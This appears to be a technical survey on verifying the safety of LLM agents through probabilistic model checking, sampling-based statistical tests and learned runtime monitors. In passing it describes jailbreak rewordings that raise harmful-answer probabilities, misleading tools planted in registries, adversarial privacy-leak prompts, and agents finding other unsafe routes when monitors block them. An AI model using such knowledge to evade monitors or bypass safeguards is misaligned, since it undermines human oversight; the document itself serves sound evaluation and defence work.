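They build a truncated tree as LLMCHECKER does, but query the language model for all texts of the same length together, so the number of successive rounds is L instead of growing with the size of the tree. A second language model labels the text at the end of each branch as harmful or safe. The program then computes the probability of harm from the ends of the branches back to the prompt, using the same recurrence as PRISM, and doesn't need Storm.

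Four openly available models refused all 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench when the program picked the most likely token each time. But the bounded probability of a harmful continuation was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, compared with 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B. A test that records one answer per request at temperature 0 would give all four the same safety score, although Mistral-7B is less safe than the others at temperature 1.

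The paper uses α = 0.99, w = 2 and L = 8. The guaranteed share of 0.99⁸, or 92%, would apply only if the two most likely tokens together always had at least 99% of the probability. At many points in a text they won't, so the retained share is unknown, and so is the gap between the reported lower bounds and the true values. The judge is another source of error because it receives only eight tokens, or about six words, and has to predict how the text will continue.

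Kapoor and colleagues compared their bounded probabilities with complete answers. For each model, they sampled 100 answers to each of 540 prompts (30 requests in 18 rewordings) and had a different model classify them. The rank correlation between the bounded probability and the share of harmful answers was between 0.53 and 0.73. The method is therefore useful for choosing which prompts to test further. A rank correlation doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate, so an operator shouldn't compare them with δ except to conclude that an agent fails. Even that conclusion depends on the judge classifying the short texts correctly.

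Rewording the request also changed the results greatly. For the most harmful of the 18 versions, the bounded probability rose to 0.144 for Llama-3.1-8B and to between 0.78 and 0.91 for the other three models. A value of 0.002 for the original wording is therefore weak evidence of what the same model does when a user phrases the request differently.

### Querying the model for an action in each state

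An agent's rules mostly concern its actions, not its exact words. A modeller can therefore make each action one step of the model and leave out the tokens. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does this for environments that are available as an MDP in PRISM's language. The language model makes the choices that the MDP leaves open.

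The tool begins in the starting state and describes it in a prompt, for example by giving a taxi's position and remaining fuel. The language model returns the name of an action. A small program parses the output and substitutes a default action if it isn't valid. The tool then adds only the states that this action can lead to, and repeats the process for each new one. Once it has covered every reachable state, no choice of action remains, so the result is a Markov chain, which Storm checks.

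They tested five small language models on three tasks and compared them with policies from reinforcement learning, a method that trains a neural network by trial and error. In Taxi, the agent has to avoid running out of fuel. In Frozen Lake, it crosses a slippery 4 × 4 grid with holes in the ice to reach a goal, and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. In Stock Market, it buys and sells shares and must not go bankrupt. The table gives the probability of failure:

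| Policy | Taxi: out of fuel | Frozen Lake: in the water | Stock Market: bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-r1:1.5b | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| llama3.2:3b | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| gemma3n:e4b | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| gemma3:4b | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| mistral:v0.3-7b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

The language models were small enough to run on an ordinary computer and are far weaker than current ones, so their failure rates are little evidence of how often today's agents fail.

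Mistral's perfect score on Frozen Lake is misleading. Its chain has four states and ten transitions, but the goal is at least six moves away, so the agent can never reach it. The counts match a policy that answers "up" in every state and slides back and forth along the top edge. Mistral avoids the water more reliably than the reinforcement learning policy only because it never tries to cross the lake. The query `P=? [ !"water" U "goal" ]`, which computes the probability of reaching the goal without falling in, would reveal this by returning 0.

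In Taxi, every chain from a language model is a single path. The chain from deepseek-r1 has six states, and in two of them deepseek-r1 gave an invalid answer, so the default action replaced it. The chain's probability of 0 is therefore a result for the language model, the prompt and the default action together, and it is misleading unless the deployed agent uses the same prompt and default action.

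Running the language models took almost all the time. On Stock Market, llama3.2 took 678 seconds for 691 states, or about one second per state. On Frozen Lake, deepseek-r1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took over four hours for 17 states, while the reinforcement learning policy took less than a second. At one second per state, an agent model with 320,000 states would need almost four days. A developer could run many queries in parallel, since the answers for different states don't depend on each other.

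All the queries in these experiments are unbounded, meaning they check whether the agent *ever* runs out of fuel, falls into the water or goes bankrupt. Since the probability of a violation within k steps can only grow with k, an agent that passes an unbounded check on a prohibition passes for every k. If it fails, it may still pass for the k at which the program stops it, and the modeller has to add a step bound such as `F<=20` to find out. For a duty to act, the probability of compliance can only grow with k, so an agent can pass the unbounded check and still fail to act before the program stops it.

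### Why a fixed seed means that only one policy is checked

The tool fixes the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, so the same prompt always produces the same answer. The prompt also contains no history, so the agent does the same thing each time it returns to a state. Gross and colleagues state that they verify deterministic policies without memory. All remaining randomness in the chain comes from the environment, such as the slippery ice.

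The reporting agent shows how much this leaves out. With a fixed seed, the tool would record only one of its three possible actions in the state "review":

| Recorded action | Share of seeds | Probability of ever closing without a report |
|---|---|---|
| file | 0.90 | 0 |
| review again | 0.08 | 0 |
| close | 0.02 | 1 |

The correct probability is about 0.0217, but no single seed gives this result. With 98% of seeds, the agent would appear perfectly safe. Averaging the results over many seeds gives 0.02, which is still too low, because an agent that reviews once with a fixed seed will review forever, while the real agent draws a new action each time.

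To check the random policy itself, the modeller needs the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. The transition probabilities of the Markov chain are then

T(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′)

For example, one cell of Frozen Lake has a hole to its right and the edge of the grid to its left. If the agent tries to move down from there, it slips to the right and into the hole a third of the time. If it tries to move left, it can only stay where it is or slip up or down. If the language model answers "down" with probability 0.3 and "left" with probability 0.7, the chance of falling in on the next step is 0.3 · 1/3 = 0.1. With a fixed seed, the language model always gives the same answer in that cell, so the calculated chance is either 1/3 or 0.

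Gross and colleagues name the missing token probabilities as the obstacle. In October 2025, Ollama, the program they used to run the models, did not provide these probabilities. They see no problem in principle, since Gross and Spieker had already checked random policies from reinforcement learning in 2024.

The token probabilities don't directly give π(a | s), because different texts ("DOWN", "down", "Down.") can result in the same action. The modeller has to add up the probabilities of all texts that lead to that action. This sum again runs over a token tree, but only for a single answer. A method like BEAVER can provide a lower and an upper bound on each action's probability, which PRISM can use directly as a probability range.

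Suppose the bounds on the reporting agent's probabilities are 0.88 to 0.93 for filing a report and 0.015 to 0.03 for closing without one. A violation within three calls is most likely when the agent files with probability 0.88 and closes with probability 0.03, which leaves 0.09 for reviewing again. The probability of a violation is then 0.03 · (1 + 0.09 + 0.09²), or about 0.033. The lowest value is about 0.016. The agent therefore certainly passes with δ = 0.05 and certainly fails with δ = 0.01. With δ = 0.025, the developer would have to expand more of the token tree to decide.

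This works less well for models that reason before they act. The probability of an action is then a sum over every chain of thought that could precede it, and these chains often have thousands of tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues avoid the sum by drawing chains at random and computing bounds only for the answer that follows each one. They drew 50 chains for each of 10 prompts per task from two reasoning models. On program code, when the chain contained a secure draft, the answer still failed the check 22% of the time for one model and 49% for the other. An operator therefore can't inspect the reasoning instead of computing bounds for the answer. Because the chains are a random sample, the result again has a confidence error.

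An agent's memory is harder to model. If the modeller adds the whole history to the state, the chain turns back into a tree. The modeller can instead change the agent so that, before each action, the program discards the conversation and gives the language model only a short summary, such as "large transaction, no report, three reviews so far". If the model of the agent has the same variables as the summary, the modeller no longer has to assume that the agent has no memory beyond the state, because the program ensures it. The agent may do its job worse without the details, and the modeller still has to describe how the customer and the database behave.

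Another option is to have the language model write a policy instead of choosing the actions itself. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), a language model receives the PRISM model of a task and writes the weights of a small neural network, which then chooses the actions. The network is deterministic and has no memory, so checking it once covers everything it can do in the modelled environment. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro wrote networks for three tasks, and in all 18 runs the network reached the best possible probability on the first attempt.

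A further test required the agent to keep a fuel reserve. In one run, the language model corrected its network until the network chose the best action in 98.4% of states, but the corrected network no longer met the safety requirement. Storm detected this, and after one more round of changes the network met the requirement again. Such networks take a fixed list of numbers as input, so they suit tasks like driving a taxi on a grid, but not tasks that involve reading a customer's emails.

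## Testing the guarantee by sampling whole runs

An operator who can run an agent many times can check the guarantee by statistical model checking, which needs neither token probabilities nor a model of the environment. The operator runs the agent n times, stops each run after k steps, marks it as compliant or not, and infers the violation probability from the number of violations. Each run counts as one trial, however its steps affect each other, so the method needs no Markov assumption and works even for an agent that remembers every earlier step.

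### What makes the runs valid evidence

The runs must be independent, and their cases must come from the distribution the claim is about. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing such distributions and drawing independent test prompts from them.

Runs of an agent can easily fail to be independent. If the test program doesn't reset the database after each run, the agent may find a report in the second run that it filed in the first. Reusing cases causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent always breaks a rule in 5% of cases and never in the others. If an operator tests 30 cases ten times each, the probability that all 300 runs comply is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. With 300 different cases, it is about 0.0000002. Repeating one case is fine if the claim concerns only that case.

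### Passing an agent that never fails the test

The simplest test passes the agent if none of the n runs breaks the rule. If the agent's violation rate is δ or higher, the probability that all n runs comply is at most (1 − δ)ⁿ. The operator wants this to be at most the confidence error β, which gives

n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − δ)

For δ = 0.01 and β = 0.05, this is 298.07, so the test needs 299 runs. Other values are:

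| δ | Runs for β = 0.05 | Runs for β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

A smaller β is cheap, but dividing δ by ten takes about ten times as many runs.

The test rarely passes a bad agent, but an agent that breaks the rule in only 0.1% of runs still has a 26% chance of failing, because a single violation in 299 runs is enough. The operator can reduce this chance with a longer test that allows some violations. A test of 473 runs with at most one violation, or 628 with at most two, gives the same guarantee. The operator has to choose the number of runs and the violation limit before the test starts.

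These numbers come from the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the range of violation rates compatible with the observed count. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, which gives a lower and an upper bound and splits the error between them. An operator who takes the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval therefore needs 368 runs without a violation to show a rate below 1%, compared with 299 for the one-sided version.

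### Estimating the violation rate

To estimate the rate p itself, the operator can use the share p̂ of runs that broke the rule. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that p̂ is off by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

The right side is at most β when n ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²). An estimate within ε = 0.01 at β = 0.05 therefore needs 18,445 runs.

The bound is the same for every p, so it requires more runs than necessary when violations are rare. Yes/no results vary most when both outcomes are equally likely. If the true rate is about 2%, an interval based on the normal distribution reaches the same width with roughly 820 runs. But this interval is unreliable when the sample contains few violations. If it contains none, the estimated variance is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 0.

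### When the agent is only slightly better than required

The reporting agent closes a case without a report with probability 0.02 / 0.92, or 2.17%, if it has enough calls to finish, so it narrowly meets the requirement of δ = 0.025. An operator who doesn't know the agent's probabilities and tests it with β = 0.05 needs 119 runs without a violation. The agent achieves this with probability 0.9783¹¹⁹, or about 7%, so the test rejects it about 93% of the time even though it meets the requirement.

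Repeating the test until the agent passes weakens the guarantee. An agent with a violation rate of exactly 2.5% completes 119 runs without a violation about 5% of the time, so it has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

To give the reporting agent an 80% chance of passing while keeping β at 0.05, the operator needs about

n ≈ [(1.645 · √(0.025 · 0.975) + 0.842 · √(0.0217 · 0.9783)) / (0.025 − 0.0217)]²

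With unrounded rates, this is roughly 13,500 runs. Here 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard normal quantiles for a 5% error and 80% power. The agent passes if it breaks the rule in at most about 307 of these runs, and on average it will break it in 293. Hoeffding's bound would require about 173,000 runs to estimate the rate to within the gap between 2.17% and 2.5%.

The cost of 13,500 runs depends on the agent. *AgentAssay* puts a complex run on a frontier model at $5 to $15, so the test would cost $67,500 to $202,500. The paper's own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents per run, and at that price the test would cost around $400.

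### Stopping early with Wald's test

A test of fixed length continues even when the result is already obvious. Wald's sequential probability ratio test checks the evidence after every run. The operator chooses a violation rate g below δ at which the agent should pass, and an acceptable chance γ of failing an agent with that rate. The score starts at 0. After each run, the operator

- adds ln(δ / g) if the run broke the rule,
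- adds ln((1 − δ) / (1 − g)), which is negative, if it complied,
- passes the agent if the score is at most ln(β / (1 − γ)),
- fails the agent if the score is at least ln((1 − β) / γ),
- runs the agent again otherwise.

The score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the results are at rate δ than at rate g. Unlike with repeated zero-failure tests, the operator can check the results at any time, because the two limits already account for repeated checks.

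For the reporting agent, let g be 2.17%, with γ = 0.20 and β = 0.05 as before. A violation adds 0.140 and a compliant run subtracts 0.0033. The agent passes at −2.77 and fails at 1.56. Wald's approximations give these average lengths:

| True violation rate | Usual result | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | pass | 870 |
| 2.17% | pass (80%) | 8,400 |
| 2.5% | fail (95%) | 5,600 |
| 10% | fail | 140 |

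The average number of runs is never much above 9,300, though a single test can take longer. A wider gap between g and δ shortens the test. With g = 1%, an agent passes after 182 runs without a violation, but the reporting agent then passes only about one time in eight, because its violation rate lies between g and δ.

*AgentAssay* uses Wald's test to check whether an agent has got worse after an update, and reports 78% fewer runs in its experiments. The savings in its worked example are less reliable. The example distinguishes a 90% pass rate from an 80% one, with error probabilities of 5% and 10%, and gives an average of 52 runs for the better agent and 34 for the worse one. Recomputing Wald's approximation gives about 54 for both.

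### PRISM's simulator samples the model, not the agent

PRISM's *Statistical Model Checking*, a page of the manual, describes four ways to sample paths with the simulator:

| Method | How it works | Suitable queries |
|---|---|---|
| CI | Confidence interval from the estimated variance and Student's t-distribution | Mainly P=? |
| ACI | The same with the normal distribution, for large samples | Mainly P=? |
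| APMC | Number of paths from Hoeffding's bound | Mainly P=? |
| SPRT | Wald's test | Thresholds such as P<0.025 |

For example, this command estimates the probability that the reporting agent files within five calls, and draws 18,445 paths to do so:

```
prism agent.prism agent.props -prop 1 -const k=5 -sim
  -simmethod apmc -simapprox 0.01 -simconf 0.05
```

PRISM generates the paths from its model file and never calls the language model. If the file has the wrong probability for closing a case, sampling more paths makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct that probability. The simulator avoids building the state space, but this doesn't help with the three-state reporting agent, since the exact calculation is faster and has no confidence error.

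PRISM's version of Wald's test places the two rates at equal distances on either side of the threshold in the query. With a threshold of 0.025 and a distance of 0.003, it distinguishes 2.2% from 2.8%, so an agent with a violation rate of 2.6% may pass more often than the chosen error suggests. To enforce δ = 0.025, the operator can set the threshold to 0.0234 and the distance to 0.0016, which makes the upper rate equal to δ. The manual uses "delta" for both this distance and the confidence error of the APMC method, neither of which is the violation allowance δ.

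Sampling the real agent requires a separate program that starts each run, supplies the case, resets the tools and records the result. Existing statistical model checkers can do part of this work. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) uses the tool MultiVeStA to control a simulation of many interacting agents, one of which consults a language model at every step. MultiVeStA estimated the average share of "happy" agents over 60 steps from 20 simulations, at 95% confidence. The version with a language model took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds for the version without one.

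Twenty runs were enough because the share hardly varied between simulations, but they would give little information about a rare violation. At the same speed, about 446 seconds per run, a 299-run test would take 37 hours and a 13,500-run test would take 70 days, unless the operator runs many copies in parallel.

### Studies that certify agents and language models

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) applies binomial bounds to agents that choose tools from a public registry, where anyone can publish a tool with a misleading description. Each trial lasts ten rounds. In each round, a language model adds five new tools, taking into account the agent's selection in the previous round. A trial counts as compliant only if the agent selects a suitable tool in all ten rounds. The trials are independent because each starts afresh, even though the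 rounds within a trial depend on each other.

Each test used 1,000 trials and a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound with β = 0.05. For two of the five kinds of interference (tools with labels such as "[official]" and near-copies of existing tools), the upper bound on the agents' probability of complying was about 0.20. By the formula, this corresponds to roughly 180 compliant trials out of 1,000. Even when the list they chose from always contained a suitable tool, the agents often failed, and the bound was still below 0.50. The language models had 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest current agents.

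To pass an agent, an operator would need to use the lower bound instead. With 1,000 trials and no violations, that bound would be 0.997, which is enough for δ = 0.003.

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to conversations. A Markov process selects a sequence of related questions, and a second language model judges whether any answer reveals dangerous information. The Markov process describes only the simulated user, so the tested model can still use the whole conversation. For the worst model, the lower bound on the probability of such an answer reached 70%. Wang and colleagues interpret an interval of 0.4 to 0.6 as meaning that at least 40% of the possible question sequences are dangerous, but this is true only if all sequences are equally likely. Otherwise, a few likely sequences could account for the whole 40%.

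Sampling also combines well with exact bounds for single prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues draw prompts at random and use BEAVER to bound the probability of a bad answer to each one. They found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B) reveals private email information with probability at least 24% under their adversarial prompts. BEAVER's bounds already account for the randomness of the answers, so the only statistical error comes from sampling the prompts.

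### When a model is the better choice

Sampling is the better choice when a δ of around 1% is enough, the agent's memory matters, or the operator has no access to token probabilities. *AgentAssay* uses sampling instead of PRISM because an agent's full state space is effectively infinite. With sampling, the operator also doesn't have to justify an abstraction.

The main weakness of sampling is that it can miss very rare violations. In one of Nazeri and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.2 3B received a harmful request at temperature 1. With 1,000 generated tokens, sampling found no harmful answer and gave an interval from 0 to 0.052 for the probability of one. The tree search used the same number of tokens and proved that the probability was at least 4 · 10⁻⁷. If that were the true probability, an operator would need to sample over seven million answers for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one.

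Testing a task in parts can reduce the number of runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests for dangerous tasks with several milestones, where the evaluator starts the agent directly at each one. Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent fails all ten tests at each. If every failure in the full task sends the agent back to the start, these 40 short tests show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts.

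This saving depends on the strong assumption that the agent's chance of reaching a milestone never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever happened earlier in the run. Limiting the average chance isn't enough. Suppose that in 1% of runs a hidden condition, such as a leaked password, makes every attempt succeed, and that all attempts fail otherwise. Separate tests of two milestones would each show a 1% success rate, and multiplying these rates gives 0.01% for reaching both. The true probability is 1%, which tests of whole runs would estimate directly.

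A PRISM model is also more convenient than sampling when the operator has many questions. The operator can check the same recorded runs against several rules, but dividing β = 0.05 among 20 rules increases the number of runs needed for the zero-failure test at δ = 0.01 from 299 to 597. Testing a longer horizon, a less reliable database or a rule thought of after reading the runs requires new runs. With a PRISM model, the operator changes a constant or adds a query, and the answer is as reliable as the model.

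Sampling can't find the worst user either, because every run needs some user to produce the messages. Yeon and colleagues expect that if the inserted tools didn't adapt to the agent's choices, the bound would be close to the result without misleading tools. A more skilful attacker than theirs might lower the bound further. PRISM's simulator has the same limitation, because it makes every open choice in an MDP uniformly at random. For the customer with the forged note and three calls, it would estimate about 0.037 instead of the maximum of 0.051. With δ = 0.04, the agent would appear to pass, although a customer in the same model can make it fail.

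## Learning a Markov chain from recorded runs

Records of whole runs show which situations the agent passed through and what it did next in each, as well as how many runs broke the rule. From these records, an operator can estimate the transition probabilities of a Markov chain and check the chain in PRISM. This needs no token probabilities, and the operator can use the same runs to check any rule or horizon that the chain's states can express. But the operator has to make the Markov assumption again.

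### From runs to a chain

In *ProbGuard*, the monitor learns its chain before the agent goes to work. To build the chain, the program

- records runs of the agent,
- replaces each recorded state with the answers to a few true-or-false questions, known as predicates,
- counts how often each combination of answers follows each other combination,
- converts the counts into probabilities,
- has PRISM compute the probability of staying safe from each state.

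In one example, a household agent must not stay out of the kitchen for longer than a time T while the stove is on. The predicates are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for at least T. Three predicates allow eight combinations, and a domain expert removes any that can't occur. When the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off, it turned the stove on in 31 of 184 transitions, or 16.85%. Another version of the example, about a fork in a microwave, has the same fraction, so the number is probably illustrative rather than measured.

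Plain fractions have a weakness. If a transition never occurs in the recorded runs, its estimated probability is zero, and PRISM treats it as impossible. The monitor therefore uses Laplace smoothing, which adds 1 to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible:

T̂(s, s′) = (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + m(s))

Here n(s, s′) is the number of recorded moves from s to s′, n(s) is the total number recorded from s, and m(s) is the number of next states that the expert allows. Transitions that the expert rules out keep probability 0. For example, a car that has crashed can't go on to reach its destination.

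Smoothing can change whether an agent passes the check. Suppose an operator records 200 decisions by the reporting agent in the state "review". The agent files 180 times, reviews again 16 times and closes without a report 4 times. The plain fractions are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the probability of a violation within three calls is 0.0217, as before. Smoothing changes the fractions to 181/203, 17/203 and 5/203, and raises the probability of a violation to 0.0269. With δ = 0.025, an agent that passed on the plain fractions now fails.

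The effect is larger in states that the agent rarely visits. If a state has five recorded visits and eight possible next states, the added counts make up 8 of the 13 counts (62%) used to estimate its transition probabilities. This caution may be useful in a monitor, but the resulting estimate is weak evidence of how the agent behaves in that state.

To check a rule with a deadline, such as "when the light turns green and the road is clear, start within 100 time units", the program combines the chain with a small automaton. The automaton starts a countdown when the rule's conditions are met, returns to idle when the car starts, and enters a violation state if the countdown runs out. PRISM then only has to compute the probability of reaching that state. The same construction would handle the full reporting rule, with a countdown that begins when a large transaction arrives.

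### How well the monitor worked

While the agent runs, the monitor looks up the current state and intervenes if the estimated probability of staying safe is below a threshold θ. It can stop the agent or add a warning to the agent's prompt and let it continue.

The household experiments used gpt-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, at temperature 0, and learned each task's chain from 30 runs. The last two columns below follow from the reported rates:

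| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Violations avoided | Completions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | – | – |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

At θ = 0.9, stopping the agent avoids 94% of the violations but loses 82% of the completed tasks. This is only slightly better than stopping runs at random before they begin, which would reduce both by the same share. Warning the agent is far more selective.

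A warning also changes the agent's behaviour. The monitor learned its chain from runs without warnings, so the chain no longer describes what the agent does after receiving one. To estimate the monitored agent's violation probability, an operator has to record new runs with the monitor switched on. Agents can also respond badly to interventions. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of transaction agents in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes.

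The driving experiments used seven scenarios in a simulator. At θ = 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on a set of safe runs, and it warned between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation. At θ = 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75%. At θ = 0.7, the longest warning time was 38.66 seconds, but this is not evidence of good prediction because the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run.

In one left-turn scenario, the chain's estimated collision risk for a slow-moving car was 47.15% with nobody ahead and 56.78% with another road user ahead. *ProbGuard* calls such estimates well calibrated. Calibration means that collisions follow in about 47% of the situations with an estimated risk of 47%, and a higher estimate in the more dangerous situation doesn't establish this. A monitor can work without calibration if dangerous states get clearly lower safety probabilities than harmless ones,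 but a check against 1 − δ needs calibration because it compares the probability itself with a limit.

### Learning while the agent is running

AgentGuard (2025) builds its MDP only during operation. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) groups it with systems that have moved from static evaluation to runtime verification. The paper argues that most work on monitoring specifies local safeguards without connecting them to requirements, simulation and evidence for auditors.

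Learning during operation lets the model adapt when the agent is updated or its tools change. An MDP separates the agent's choice of action from the action's outcome, so the operator can see whether a failure comes from a bad decision or an unreliable tool. But it leaves less data for each estimate. If a state has 200 visits and four equally frequent actions, each action's outcome probabilities are estimated from only 50 observations.

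If a monitor stops every run that reaches a suspicious state, it never observes how many of those runs would have ended in a violation, so it cannot correct a wrong estimate for that state. A model learned only during operation also comes too late to help decide whether to deploy the agent.

### What the PAC analysis covers

With 30 runs per task, the estimated probabilities may be far from the true ones. A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee limits this error by ensuring that, with probability at least 1 − β over the recorded runs, the violation probability computed from the learned chain is within ε of the true one.

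An earlier wording of the theorem in *ProbGuard* promises this for any safety property. The proof in the current version covers only properties about reaching or avoiding a set of states, and the abstract now merely says that the method "admits a PAC-style analysis". The theorem takes its sample sizes from work by Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020). With M for the number of states, every state s needs

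n(s) ≥ (1.1 · B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2M/β) · v(s)

recorded visits. The factor v(s) is the largest value, over all next states s′, of

1/4 − (|1/2 − n(s, s′)/n(s)| − 2ε/3)²

It is close to 1/4 if some transition has a probability near one half, and smaller if all probabilities are near 0 or 1. This placement of the maximum follows the proof. The formula in the main text puts the maximum inside the brackets, which can reduce the required number of visits to a quarter of what the proof's version gives, so the proof's version is safer.

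B measures how much an error in the transition probabilities can be magnified in the final answer. The earlier agent breaks a rule with probability 0.0005 per step and finishes safely with the same probability, so it eventually breaks the rule with probability 0.5. If the operator estimates the per-step risk of a violation as 0.001, the answer becomes 0.667. The error in the answer, 0.167, is more than 300 times the error of 0.0005 in the estimate, because the agent spends so many steps in the same state.

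*ProbGuard* reports B between 1 and 481 for household tasks, where the agent moves steadily from one stage to the next. In driving, the car stays in the same abstract state with probability above 99.9% per step, and B is between 10⁷ and 10⁸, which makes the bound useless in practice.

A step bound limits this growth. If the learned probability of every set of next states is within e of the true one, the probability of any event within k steps is off by at most k · e. In the example above, the error over 20 steps is at most 20 · 0.0005 = 0.01. So if k is small compared with B, a finite horizon makes learned chains more reliable as well as easier to compute with.

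According to the paper, household tasks need between 530 and 10⁵ runs for ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05. The upper figure is hard to reconcile with the formula, which gives over 15 million visits to each state when B = 481. The experiments' 30 runs are too few by any of these figures, as the paper acknowledges. An accuracy of ε = 0.1 is also far too coarse for an allowance of δ = 0.01. Reducing ε to 0.005 multiplies the required number of runs by about 400, so even the lowest figure rises from 530 to roughly 212,000.

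The paper also gives a weaker guarantee for plain fractions, which covers only the property being checked and needs 185 to 1,016 runs. Hoeffding's inequality also requires 185 runs to estimate a single probability to within 0.1 by counting violations in whole runs, so the chain saves no runs when only one property is checked.

All these sample sizes are based on the assumption that the agent is a Markov chain over the chosen predicates. The algorithm also draws its inputs uniformly by default, but some of a bank's cases are more common than others.

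### Carrying the uncertainty through PRISM

Four of the reporting agent's 200 recorded decisions were unreported closures. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of an unreported closure runs from about 0.5% to 5%. The calculation with the observed fractions gave a violation probability of 0.0217, below δ = 0.025, but the data don't establish that the agent passes, because they are also compatible with twice the observed rate of unreported closures.

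An interval Markov chain keeps this uncertainty in the model. Each transition has a lower and an upper limit, and the model stands for every choice of probabilities within the limits that sums to 1. In PRISM, the modeller writes the ranges in place of the numbers. With limits rounded outwards, the reporting agent's command becomes

```
[] s=0 -> [0.849,0.938]:(s'=1) + [0.046,0.127]:(s'=0)
        + [0.005,0.051]:(s'=2);
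```

In each round of the calculation, PRISM now also picks the probabilities that make the result as high or as low as possible. For the highest risk, the agent closes without a report with probability 0.051 and files with probability 0.849, which leaves 0.100 for reviewing again. After three calls, the violation probability is

0.051 · (1 + 0.100 + 0.100²) ≈ 0.057

The lowest value is about 0.005, so the agent passes for δ = 0.06 and fails for δ = 0.005. For values of δ in between, the data are insufficient to determine whether it passes.

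The 95% confidence applies to each of the three ranges separately. To keep the overall error probability at 0.05, the operator has to divide β among them, as when checking several rules. A chain with 100 states and five transitions from each has 500 ranges, so each would need β = 0.05/500 = 0.0001, which makes every range wider.

More runs narrow the ranges, but for the reporting agent, learning a chain takes no fewer runs than counting violations. Every finished run contains exactly one decision to file or to close, so the operator would still need around 13,500 runs for a good chance of showing that the agent meets δ = 0.025.

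A chain can reduce the number of runs needed when a violation takes several steps and many runs pass through the same states. Suppose a violation requires three errors in a row, each in a different state, and the records show 20 errors in 200 visits to each of these states. The upper end of each 95% interval for the error probability is 0.15, so the probability of all three errors is at most 0.15³, or 0.0034. The operator would need about 760 whole runs without a violation to show the same bound at the same confidence. The saving depends on many runs reaching the later states without the earlier errors. It also depends on the assumption that an agent that has just made two errors is no more likely to make the third than an agent that has made none.

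### When a merged state hides a difference

This assumption can fail badly. Suppose half of an agent's runs are always safe, while the other half break a rule with probability 0.2 at each step. The difference might come from a misleading document that half the customers attach. None of the predicates depends on the document, so both kinds of run are in the same state until a violation occurs.

An operator records many runs of up to ten steps and fits a chain with one working state and one violation state. On average, a run contains 0.446 violations and 7.23 steps, so the estimated rate is 0.446 / 7.23 = 0.062 per step. The chain then gives these violation probabilities:

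| Within k steps | True probability | Learned chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The chain's risk estimate is too low at short horizons and too high at long ones. With k = 2 and δ = 0.15, the agent would pass even though its true violation probability is 0.18.

More data doesn't correct the estimate. With a million runs, it converges to 0.062, and the interval around it becomes so narrow that the wrong answer looks certain. *ProbGuard* acknowledges that its PAC analysis doesn't cover errors from an inadequate choice of predicates.

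Merging states is harmless if the chain is *lumpable*. This means that any two states s and t in the same group have the same probability of moving to each group G:

Σ T(s, u) = Σ T(t, u), where both sums run over all states u in G

If the condition holds, and the states in each group also agree on the facts the rule mentions, the merged chain gives exactly the same probabilities as the original for every k. In the example, the two kinds of run move to the violation state with probabilities 0 and 0.2, so they don't belong in the same group.

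The stove example has the same problem. If T is ten minutes, an agent that has been away for one minute and an agent that has been away for nine both have the answers "stove on", "not in the kitchen" and "not yet away for T". The second agent is in much more danger, but the chain gives the same risk estimate for both. The countdown from the traffic-light rule would solve this, because it records how much time is left.

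### Merging states without averaging

Merging states that behave differently can still give a valid bound. *Probabilistic Model Checking Modulo Theories*, by Wachter, Zhang and Hermanns, also describes states by predicates. When the states in a group behave differently, the merged state keeps each behaviour as a nondeterministic choice, as in an MDP, instead of averaging them. The maximum probability of harm in the merged model is then an upper bound on the true probability.

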